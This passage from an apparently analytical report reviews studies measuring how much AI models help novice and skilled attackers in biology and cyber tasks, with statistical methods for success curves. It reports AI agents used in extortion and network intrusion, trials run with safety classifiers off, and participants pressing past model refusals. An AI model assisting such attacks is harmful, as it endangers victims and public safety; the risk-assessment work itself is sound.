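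It is more practical to begin with the four broad classes and split one only when the parts pass the tests. A grid with skill, resources and access as separate dimensions would be more thorough, but three levels of skill, three of resources and two of access already make 18 curves, and there is almost no evidence for most of them. Insiders will often pass the tests as a separate class, but rich amateurs probably won't, because there are so few of them that nobody could count their attempts or find people to test. An analyst can treat rich amateurs as a separate scenario to check whether the overall estimate would change much if a few existed.

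For hacking, the four classes line up fairly well with RAND's levels. Novices correspond to the lower part of OC1, skilled individuals to the rest of OC1 and OC2, organised groups to OC3 without the insiders, and state programmes to OC4 and OC5. The curves at these levels clearly differ for some methods. RAND found eight methods of attack that were probably infeasible below OC4 and feasible at OC4 or OC5. The curves may not differ for other methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported that experts considered several methods feasible even at OC1, including the use of exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these depend on the defender's mistakes. If a target is so careless that anyone can get in, a single class is enough.

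Lower levels are also easier to learn about than higher ones. A researcher can afford to hire someone who resembles the OC2 benchmark for several weeks, but nobody will hire a thousand people for years to study OC5. RAND's experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the levels below.

### Does skill still separate attackers?

The main objection to sorting attackers by skill is that AI may be making skill a poor way to sort them. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who in early 2025 used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. They argue that we can no longer assume an attacker's sophistication is linked to the complexity of the attack when AI can supply expertise instantly. If they are right, we can infer little about what attackers can do from classing them as "novices".

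The largest dataset on this comes from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, and gave each account a risk score out of 100. Up to 35 points were for the threat from the person, based on clear intent, technical sophistication, intelligence about them and attempts to avoid detection. Up to 35 more were for the model's capacity to enable the requested harm, including whether the person used an interface that can automate actions, and up to 30 were for the actual or potential impact.

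Technical sophistication was a weak predictor of the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues removed it from the score, to avoid comparing it with itself, and found a correlation of only 0.28 with the remaining components. Differences in skill therefore account, statistically, for about 8% of the variation in those components. The number of different techniques an account used was an equally weak predictor, at 0.27. High-scoring accounts stood out by the kind of work the person asked for. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for all accounts.

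Guru and colleagues concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. They use "orchestration" to mean the software that lets a model carry out many stages of an attack on its own. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many techniques as the highest-scoring account, which belonged to the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of that rise, as they acknowledge.

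This seriously challenges the practice of sorting attackers by how skilled they look. But the 0.28 correlation has several weaknesses as evidence about success curves, and the first is how the accounts were selected. The data include only accounts that Anthropic noticed and banned, and Guru and colleagues kept only those with enough detail about their activity to classify. This leaves out skilled attackers who concealed what they were doing and clumsy ones who were blocked before they did much. Such selection can shrink a correlation. Suppose skill and dangerousness are normally distributed among all attackers with a correlation of 0.6, and investigators see only the half with the highest sum of the two. The correlation in that half falls to about 0.18, because anyone with little skill had to be unusually dangerous to be included. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's selection worked this way,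 and a different kind of selection could have raised the correlation.

The measure of skill is also indirect, because Claude graded it from each account's prompts and use of tools. This method can underrate an expert who asks the model for routine code to save time, or overrate a beginner who pastes in somebody else's code. Noise in the grades lowers the measured correlation. If half the variation in the grades were noise, a measured correlation of 0.28 would correspond to a true one of about 0.40, which is still not strong.

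Guru and colleagues also report that removing sophistication from the score leaves the top six accounts in the same order and barely changes the ranking of all 832 (rank correlation 0.96). I don't find this very informative, because sophistication is one of four components in a part of the score worth 35 points out of 100, and removing a small component from a total usually leaves the order much the same.

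The score measures how much a model could enable an account's activity and how bad the consequences were or might have been. The biggest problem is that it doesn't measure success, and this would be true even if the measurement were perfect. There is no record of which attempts reached a defined outcome, how much effort they took, or how the same people would have done without Claude. Success could therefore depend heavily on skill even if the score is unrelated to it. For example, if a model added one percentage point to everybody's chance of success, novices might go from 0.1% to 1.1% and experts from 20% to 21%. An accurate measure of the model's contribution would be the same for both groups, even though experts would still succeed about 19 times as often.

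So the study doesn't show that novices and experts now share a curve, but it does count against some common shortcuts. Analysts shouldn't assume that the model gives the most help to either the least skilled or the most skilled attackers without evidence about the harm in question. They also shouldn't classify real attackers by the number of techniques they use or by how sophisticated their requests seem. And if people with little skill are now carrying out work inside victims' networks, as Guru and colleagues report, analysts should revisit the list of feasible attacks for each tier when a new model comes out.

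Attacker classes should be defined by the training, money, access and materials that attackers have before they use the AI system. Otherwise, the estimated uplift for each class can miss the system's effect. Suppose there are 1,000 novices with a 0.1% chance of success and 100 skilled individuals with a 10% chance, and an AI system raises 50 of the novices to the skilled level. If those 50 stay in the novice class, its average success rate rises about sixfold, to 0.6%, and the estimate correctly shows a large uplift for novices. If the analyst moves them into the skilled class because of their new performance, both classes have the same success rates as before, and the estimated uplift for each is zero. The expected number of successes rises from 11 to about 16 either way, but in the second case the increase appears to come from there being more skilled attackers rather than from the AI system.

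Skill is a better basis for attacker classes than orchestration, even if Guru and colleagues are right about orchestration's importance. The software that runs a model through an attack can be shared, so someone who couldn't build it last month may be using it today. It is better to treat this software as part of the AI system under assessment and give it to test subjects in every class. A trial that does this, with people of known skill, a fixed task and a comparison group without the model, can measure directly what evidence from the banned accounts could only suggest.

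## Measuring novices: controlled trials in biology

In the clearest example of such a trial, Hong and colleagues brought 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 and gave half of them access to AI models. The trial's design determines what its result can contribute to a success curve.

### Designing the trial

The researchers counted adults as novices if they had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques involved. Most participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological sciences and about a third from other technical fields. They averaged about 115 on a test of nonverbal reasoning, compared with 100 for the general population. They resemble OpenAI's novice with "a basic relevant technical background" more than a random member of the public.

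Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so a trial needs harmless tasks that require similar skills. Hong and colleagues chose five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence: accurate pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning), producing a virus that doesn't cause disease, and measuring RNA. They used unrelated materials in different tasks so that the products could not be combined into anything harmful. Participants received goals rather than instructions and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

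An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Without random assignment, any difference in results might reflect the kind of person who chooses to use AI. Everyone had four hours of AI training beforehand. The internet-only group could not use chatbots or AI search summaries, and nobody in either group could message an outsider for help. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off, so the trial measured how much the models helped without that layer of safeguards.

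Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, a total of 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

Participants knew whether they had AI, but the people scoring their work did not. Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups together before anyone assessed them. This practice, called blinding, stops a scorer's expectations from affecting the result.

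The researchers also chose a primary endpoint, the outcome that serves as the main test, before the work began. It was completing all three of cell culture, cloning and virus production. With five tasks and several ways to measure each, a team that chose its main result afterwards could easily find one that looked impressive. The main analysis kept all participants in the groups they were originally assigned to, and counted the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions as not having finished. Dropping them could have biased the comparison if frustrated people were more likely to leave one group than the other.

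### Results in the laboratory

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

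Each of the last four tasks had a milestone that participants could reach without completing the task. Some of the task completion rates below are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | Milestone, internet | Milestone, AI | Completed, internet | Completed, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | – | – | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| Cell culture | 64.5% | 75.3% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
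| Molecular cloning | 23.7% | 28.6% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 13.2% | 13.0% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| RNA measurement | 9.2% | 18.2% | 6.6% | 10.4% |

(In virus production, the milestone and the final test measured different things, which is how more people in the AI group could pass the second than the first.)

None of these differences is statistically significant, though cell culture comes closest (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. This result deserves less weight than the primary endpoint because it is one of several tests and covers people selected partly by what they did after the trial started.

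Each task alone had too small a sample, so Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model after the fact. They assumed that AI has a similar but not identical effect on each task, and that some participants are more able than others. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and about an 85% chance that it is above 1.

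An attack requires several tasks. In the same model, the estimated ratio for completing the core three-task sequence is only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, whereas cubing the single-task ratio of 1.42 would give nearly 3. One reason for the difference is that the same people tend to succeed at every task. Helping someone through cell culture doesn't increase the number who complete the sequence if that person then fails at cloning.

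The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them, all but the completion of cloning. Depending on the task, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped people get further. These results are better evidence of some benefit than the primary endpoint, but the count of 21 out of 22 overstates their strength. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has already passed the first four, so an early lead carries forward. Some early steps also require little skill, such as reporting that one has started or requesting materials, whether or not they are the correct ones. In cloning, the AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group but requested the correct ones at about the same rate.

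Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, even though judging the health of cells is largely visual. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

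### Results on paper

Novices gain much more from AI when the whole task takes place on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested two groups. Ten people with mostly non-technical backgrounds, such as English and film, answered questions from six benchmarks over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, typically did one long task each, with or without AI.

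Alternating compares each person with themselves, so differences in ability matter less. But it isn't random assignment, and people may carry what they learn from an AI model into the next question they answer without one, which would make the measured gain too small. The larger problem is that all the answers to the six sets of questions, about 200 questions in total, came from ten people. We therefore learn more about those questions than about novices in general.

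The eight benchmarks covered subjects such as troubleshooting virology experiments, handling human pathogens, interpreting DNA sequences and programming simulated laboratory robots. Participants had 1.5 to 13 hours per task. After statistical adjustment, AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval is for a ratio of odds, where odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure.

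People with AI did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. With AI, scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on virology troubleshooting and from 10.4% to 41.3% on human pathogens. The exception was a long virology design task, where the AI group scored 53.4% and the internet group 58.2%. The researchers suspect that AI would have helped mainly by finding the key scientific paper, which both groups were given at the start. The instructions also accidentally left out a required section, so this result is hard to interpret.

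With AI, novices outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert comparison. They scored 27.7% on virology troubleshooting, against 22.2% for the experts, but the experts scored higher on molecular biology, 32.5% to 25.3%. The novices had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had only 15 to 30. Novices with and without AI had the same time limit, so extra time doesn't explain the large gap between those two groups. But the experts might have overtaken the novices with another hour, so success curves should compare novices and experts at the same amount of effort.

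AI models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On molecular biology questions, a model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices with AI. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. A few participants had found questions from that benchmark posted in full online, so this result is weak evidence that people improve on what the model can do alone.

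The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a large gain in written work. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used leading models to write laboratory protocols for recreating a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people using the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI scores the protocols that AI models write on a ten-point scale, where anything below five lacks an essential component, and has checked selected protocols in a laboratory.

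Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes 4.7 times the odds as "almost five times more likely", which is accurate only if success was rare without AI. If 1% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, the rate with AI would be 4.5%. If 10% did, it would be 34%, and if half did, 82%. An analyst needs both success rates, or at least the internet group's, before putting this result on a curve. Transformer also quotes the institute's internal finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks". That finding doesn't measure uplift by itself, because five people in Hong's internet group also succeeded at three hard tasks.

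### Why the laboratory gain was smaller

Chance probably doesn't fully explain the gap between the studies, because a 3.5-fold gain is above the upper end of the laboratory estimate for a typical task, which is 2.62-fold. The studies also differed in their participants, tasks and time limits, so some gap is unsurprising.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual skills and judgement that are hard to convey in text. The popularity of YouTube is consistent with this explanation, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may teach such skills better than conversation. But their results on individual tasks partly conflict with it. They had expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded, and AI seemed to help most with this task. AI's worst result was in cloning, which depends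 heavily on analysing DNA sequences on a computer.

The models' mistakes explain the cloning result better. The models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that a beginner would struggle to notice. If this is right, the laboratory gain was small partly because mid-2025 models were bad at a step everyone had to complete, and the gain could grow quickly once models improve at that step.

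Novices may also have used the models badly. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone scored well enough that participants would often have done better by copying their answers. Hong and colleagues found that heavier use of AI didn't predict success in cell culture, and they take this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and results. That evidence is weak because people who are struggling may ask for more help, so heavy use could be common among both the most and least skilful users.

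Written test questions also describe the problem for novices, in technical language they can paste into a chatbot without understanding it. In a laboratory, novices have to notice that something has gone wrong and work out which detail matters before they can ask about it. This difference seems the most likely reason for much of the gap, though neither study tested it directly.

A trial could separate these explanations by adding a third group whose AI system watches the work through a camera and points out problems without being asked. If that group did much better than people with an ordinary chatbot, the difficulty would mostly be knowing what to ask. If it did no better, poor manual skill or errors in the advice would be more plausible explanations.

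A success curve should rely more on the laboratory result than on the written results, because the harm requires physical work. The written results are still useful for estimating how much faster an attacker could plan. Even the laboratory result covers only part of an attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials and never required participants to combine the tasks into one project, so a real novice would face obstacles that these volunteers didn't. But a real attacker could ask other people for help and study at home, which the trial prohibited.

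### From completion times to a curve

A trial's headline percentage is one point on a success curve. To draw the rest, researchers need to know when each person finished, and what to do about people who left or ran out of time. The usual method is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Whenever somebody succeeds, it uses the share of people still trying who succeeded at that moment:

$$\hat p(t) = 1 - \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{s_i}{n_i}\right)$$

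Here $s_i$ is the number who succeed at time $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number still trying just before $t_i$. The product is the estimated chance of not having succeeded by time $t$.

Suppose ten novices start an eight-week trial. One succeeds in week 3, two leave in week 4, one succeeds in week 6, and the other six run out of time. After week 3, the estimated chance of not having succeeded is 9/10. Seven people remain when the second person succeeds, so this chance falls to 9/10 × 6/7, or 77%. The estimated chance of success by week 8 is therefore 23%, whereas counting the two who left as failures gives 20%.

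The 20% is the share who succeed when people are free to quit, while the 23% estimates the share who would succeed if everyone continued to the end. The success curve $p_k(t)$ requires the 23% figure, because the persistence distribution already accounts for quitting and using 20% would count it twice. But the 23% is accurate only if the two people who left were as likely to succeed as those who stayed, and people often leave because they are failing. If both would certainly have failed, the correct figure is 20%.

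Hong and colleagues drew curves of this kind. In cell culture, half of the AI group had succeeded by about day 31, compared with day 45 for the internet group. People with AI spent an average of 33 days without success, compared with 39 for the internet group, counting anyone who didn't succeed during the trial as 53 days, its full length. For the core sequence, both averages were about 52 days because hardly anyone finished, so the trial provides almost no information about whether AI made people faster.

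These curves use calendar days, which are an imperfect measure of effort because participants divided their hours among several tasks and the researchers released tasks at different times. Plotting working hours instead would require a log of what each person worked on.

Extending the curve beyond the trial is much riskier. The toy formula from earlier in this report shows how much depends on the assumed shape. Suppose success is impossible for the first four weeks, and the curve then passes through the internet group's 6.6% at eight weeks. Three ceilings fit that point equally well.

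| Assumed ceiling | By 8 weeks | By 26 weeks | By 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 20% | 6.6% | 17.8% | 19.8% |
| 100% | 6.6% | 31.2% | 55.8% |

After a year, the estimates differ by a factor of eight. Attackers who would keep going for a year matter a great deal to the risk, but this part of the curve depends almost entirely on the assumed ceiling. Completion times can help a little, since a burst of successes near the end suggests that more would have followed. The best remedy is to pay a random subset of participants to continue for several more months. If that is too expensive, the analyst should estimate the risk under several assumed ceilings.

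The AI group's better progress through the early steps is a reason to expect it to pull ahead in a longer trial, unless a later step stops both groups, as cloning might have.

### When nobody succeeds

Many of the harms that worry governments are harder than Hong's tasks, and a trial might well end without a single success. That would not show that success is impossible. If each person's chance of success is $p$, the chance that all $n$ participants fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the trial fails to exclude with 95% confidence:

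$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

A trial with 75 participants, the size of one of Hong's groups, would exclude only rates above a $p_{\max}$ of 3.9%. Dividing three by the number of participants gives a quick approximation of $p_{\max}$.

| Participants, none successful | Highest success rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 75 | 3.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A rate of 3.9% would mean 39 successes in every 1,000 attempts, which would be catastrophic if the pathogen were dangerous. The bound also applies only to people like the participants, working for as long as they did. If nobody succeeds in either group, the trial can't rule out a large uplift. The true rates could be 0.01% without AI and 3% with it, and two groups of 75 would still produce no successes about one time in ten.

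A larger trial is rarely practical, since 3,000 participants would need about 20 times the laboratory space that Hong and colleagues used. Researchers can instead measure easier stages and multiply their success rates, but this underestimates overall success when the same people tend to pass every stage. In the internet group, 11.8% produced the virus, which already required success in cell culture, and 18.4% completed cloning. If the two were unrelated, 2.2% of the group would have completed everything, but 6.6% did, three times as many. Five successes are too few to measure this gap precisely, but analysts who multiply stages should still record who passed each one and estimate later success rates only from people who passed the earlier stages.

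### Trials with newer models

As of October 2026, no published trial appears to have tested novices in a laboratory with 2026 models. Hong's participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 became available to them only about two weeks before the trial ended. Trials with trained biologists can't substitute for a newer novice trial because they measure a different class of attacker.

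The result for cloning may already be out of date. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make far fewer errors in sequence analysis, one of the main weaknesses they observed. They warn against using their results to estimate the worst case for what leading AI can do, or to predict the effect of models connected to automated laboratory equipment.

The internet group's result should stay accurate for longer, because better models don't change what people can do without them. An analyst estimating a novice curve today can keep 6.6% as the baseline for this task, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 15%, if the baseline is meant to exclude AI entirely. The curve with AI needs a wider range than the 2025 data alone would give, with most of the added width above the 2025 estimate.

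## Comparing novices with skilled people

To find out whether AI helps novices more than skilled people, researchers need a trial that includes both groups. They randomly give AI to some members of each group and then compare the two uplifts, a step that is easy to get wrong.

Suppose a trial compares novices and skilled people, with and without AI, and puts 100 people in each of the four groups. Among novices, 10% succeed without AI and 22% with it. Among skilled people, 50% succeed without AI and 60% with it. The novices' gain of 12 percentage points is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 22 points. The skilled people's gain of 10 points isn't significant, because its interval runs from about −4 to 24. The trial gives almost no evidence about which group gains more, because the two gains differ by only 2 points, with a margin of error of 17 points either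 way. It therefore doesn't show that AI helps novices but not skilled people.

The correct test subtracts one uplift from the other:

$$D = (a_N - b_N) - (a_S - b_S)$$

Here $a$ is the success rate with AI and $b$ the rate without it, for novices ($N$) and skilled people ($S$). With four separate groups, the 95% margin of error on $D$ is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\sum_{g=1}^{4} \frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{n_g}}$$

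where $p_g$ is the success rate in group $g$ and $n_g$ is the number of people in it. Chance variation in all four groups adds up, which makes $D$ hard to estimate. If the groups are the same size and have similar success rates, the margin on $D$ is twice the margin on the overall uplift (everyone with AI against everyone without). Measuring the gap between classes as precisely as the average benefit therefore takes about four times as many people.

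### The RAND trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a trial of this kind that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted hacking challenges that covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of steps that leads to a complete attack. Half of the participants had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

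The trial compared novices with "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cyber security. Neither group represents professional hackers, because RAND wanted to study attackers below that level. The technical participants therefore represent only the lower part of the skilled individual class.

| Effect of AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the easiest chain | +18 points | +5 points |
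| Speed, among those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |
| Completion of the harder chains | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI | The same |

Both results favour novices, but the evidence is weak. The differences in speed were not statistically significant, and the effects on completing the chains were generally not significant in either tier. Aguirre and colleagues also call the evidence for a larger uplift among novices limited.

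The gap between the uplifts on the easiest chain is 13 points. If the four groups were about equal, each had about 39 people. The margin of error is widest when every group has a 50% success rate, and in that case it is

$$1.96\sqrt{4 \times \frac{0.25}{39}} \approx 0.31$$

or 31 points. The true gap could then be anywhere from 44 points in favour of novices to 18 in favour of technical participants. Success rates further from 50% would narrow the margin, but not enough to matter. With rates of 5% and 23% for novices and 20% and 25% for technical participants, for example, it would still be about 24 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 13 points, a trial would need up to 464 people per group, or nearly 1,900 in total.

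An analyst who needs a number for each class can get better estimates through partial pooling, which moves the measured uplifts of 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants towards their average of 11.5. This adjusts for random error, which tends to exaggerate differences between small groups. The size of the adjustment depends on how much the analyst expects the true uplifts to vary. If that variation has a standard deviation of 10 points, and each measured uplift has the worst-case standard error of about 11, the estimates become roughly 14 points for novices and 9 for technical participants. The estimate for novices is still higher, but these figures are a poor basis for any decision that depends on the gap.

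The harder chains tell us even less about the gap, because both groups failed them completely, which would hide any difference in skill. This result is also specific to the AI tools of the time. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that newer AI agents solved every challenge in under an hour.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. In a risk estimate, basic skills shift the success curve to the left, while motivation changes the persistence distribution. If some of the 18 points came from people who would otherwise have given up, an analyst who uses all 18 for the curve and also assumes greater persistence will count those points twice. Researchers can separate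 the two effects by recording when each participant stops working.

The speed figures also include only people who finished, which can hide some of AI's effect. For example, four novices might need 3, 5, 9 and 12 hours without AI, in a trial that lasts eight hours. Two would finish, in an average of 4 hours. If AI halved everyone's time, all four would finish, in an average of 3.6 hours. Finishers would then look only 1.1 times faster, even though everyone worked twice as fast, because the average would now include the slower people. The figure of 2.2 could therefore understate the benefit to novices. A Kaplan–Meier curve avoids this problem by including people who run out of time.

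Refusals also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. If technical participants are better at explaining why a request is legitimate, refusals would widen the gap in their favour, and novices could gain more from AI in the same trial without safeguards.

### Who gains more depends on the measure

Even with perfect data, whether novices or skilled people gain more from AI can depend on how the analyst measures the gain. If AI raises novices' success rate from 5% to 15% and skilled people's from 60% to 75%, skilled people gain more percentage points (15 versus 10), but novices gain more in relative terms because their rate triples while skilled people's rises by a quarter.

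| Measure | Novices | Skilled people | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in success | 10 points | 15 points | Skilled people |
| Ratio of success rates | 3 | 1.25 | Novices |
| Odds ratio | 3.4 | 2 | Novices |
| Share of failures that AI prevents | 11% | 38% | Skilled people |

All four measures are correct. When two classes start from different baselines, an AI system that helps them equally on one measure will usually help them unequally on the others. The claim that novices gain more is therefore incomplete without a measure. Researchers should choose the measure before they see the data, so that they can't pick whichever one supports the conclusion they prefer.

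The final risk estimate depends on the difference between success rates with and without AI, but the difference measured in a trial often doesn't carry over to the real world, where success is usually much rarer. Suppose AI raises success from 20% to 30% on a simplified task, and an analyst thinks 1% of real attempts succeed without AI. Adding the same 10 percentage points gives 11%, an implausibly large increase. Keeping the ratio of 1.5 gives 1.5%, and keeping the odds ratio of 1.71 gives 1.7%.

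In the other direction, applying the same ratio to a skilled class with an 80% baseline gives an impossible success rate of 120%, while the odds ratio gives 87%. Odds ratios are a reasonable default for moving between baselines because they never produce a rate above 100%, but the resulting estimate can still be wrong. For example, AI may have a large effect on an easy task because it supplies missing knowledge, and no effect on a real attack because the obstacle is a locked door. The analyst should try at least two measures and see whether the conclusion changes.

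RAND's 13-point gap could also disappear if gains were measured in odds instead of percentage points. Suppose technical participants went from 90% to 95% on the easiest chain and novices from 40% to 58%. These invented rates match the published gains of 5 and 18 points, but the odds of success roughly double in both groups. The technical participants would have gained fewer points because they had less room to improve.

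### Competition teams

Data from a hacking competition suggest that skilled people gain more from AI, at least in speed. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a March 2026 report by Hack The Box, which sells cyber security training, compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams. The teams competed on 36 challenges over three days in November 2025. The company then repeated the comparison for only the highest-ranked teams.

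| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to human-only teams | Speed with AI, relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All active teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | – |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

The advantage of AI teams over human-only teams in solving challenges shrinks towards the top of the ranking, where the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. The advantage in speed grows towards the top, so strong teams gained more than weaker teams only in speed.

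Hack The Box also gives solve rates of 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of only 1.7. These rates appear to cover only teams that solved at least one challenge. About 73% of active AI teams did so, compared with 46% of human-only teams, so including the rest would lower the rates to roughly 20% and 7%, a ratio of 2.7. The remaining difference probably arises because the company calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few teams solved. For example, if AI teams solve 40% of attempts at one challenge and 5% at another, and human teams solve 20% and 1%, the ratios are 2 and 5. Their average is 3.5, although the AI teams' overall solve rate is only 2.1 times as high.

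The bigger problem is using final rank to measure skill. AI can improve a team's rank, so a mediocre team with a good agent may appear among the elite. If the company ranked all teams together, the solve-rate advantage had to shrink near the top, because teams with similar ranks have solved similar numbers of challenges. If it ranked AI and human-only teams separately, the top 5% contained only six AI teams. Either way, the table doesn't show how the same skilled team would perform with and without AI.

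Teams also chose whether to enter with AI and which tools to use. Those that built or bought good agents may have been more experienced, better funded or more determined, and any of these could explain part of their advantage. The event had no random assignment, although Hack The Box calls it a controlled comparison. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells cyber security training and its report advises employers to train staff in both cyber security and the use of AI agents.

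Press accounts differ on the speed of ordinary teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes AI teams as slightly slower on average, which contradicts the company's figure of 43% faster. All three accounts report that the top AI teams were several times faster than the top human-only teams, so that finding deserves more confidence than the figures for average speed. However, it compares only teams that solved a challenge, which is also a problem with RAND's finishing times.

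If AI does make elite attackers faster, this could matter even where their chance of success per attempt barely changes. A skilled group that completes an attack in a quarter of the time can attack up to four times as many targets in a year, if its working time is the limit. In a risk estimate, this increase belongs in the number of attempts. A trial that gives each participant one target and records only whether they succeed would miss it.

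Skilled teams may also be quicker to adopt AI. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 54 teams in a different competition in 2026 had registered accounts for AI agents, including 17 of the top 25 teams but only 33 of the top 100. The company warns that this doesn't prove the agents caused the stronger performance. The pattern matters for a risk estimate either way, because the average uplift for a class of attackers depends on how many of them use AI and how much each user gains.

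### Differences among novices

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, tests for differences among novices. A "script kiddie" is an unskilled attacker who relies on other people's code. In the paper's human study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight hacking tasks, using either code from mid-2025 language models or the internet alone. The researchers divided each task into steps to give credit for partial progress, and experts checked the steps for feasibility.

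Participants with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis, which treated each task as a separate small experiment, also favored participants with the code, but the result was not significant. It estimated a 59% probability (interval 46% to 72%) that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than a randomly chosen person without it, where 50% would mean no effect.

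Among people who did tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. This fits the idea that AI levels out differences in skill, which Aguirre and colleagues also mention as an explanation for their results.

Luck could produce some of the same pattern. People who score badly on one task have often been unlucky, so they tend to do better next time even without help. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If half the variation in scores came from luck, the gap between the people who did well on a first test and those who did badly would shrink by half on a second test, even if nobody had AI. Researchers can avoid this by ranking participants on a separate test before the experiment.

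The result is also weak evidence about professionals. A weak novice may gain more than a strong novice because the code supplies basic programming, but an expert might gain more than either by using the same model on a harder problem. Che and colleagues could not check this because they had no skilled group.

### Trained biologists

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) was an early attempt to compare skill levels in biology. In the study, 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, now a very old model.

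GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by an average of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The 0.63-point gap between the two accuracy gains is smaller than its margin of error, which would be about 0.8 points with 25 people per group even if the standard deviation between people were only 1 point.

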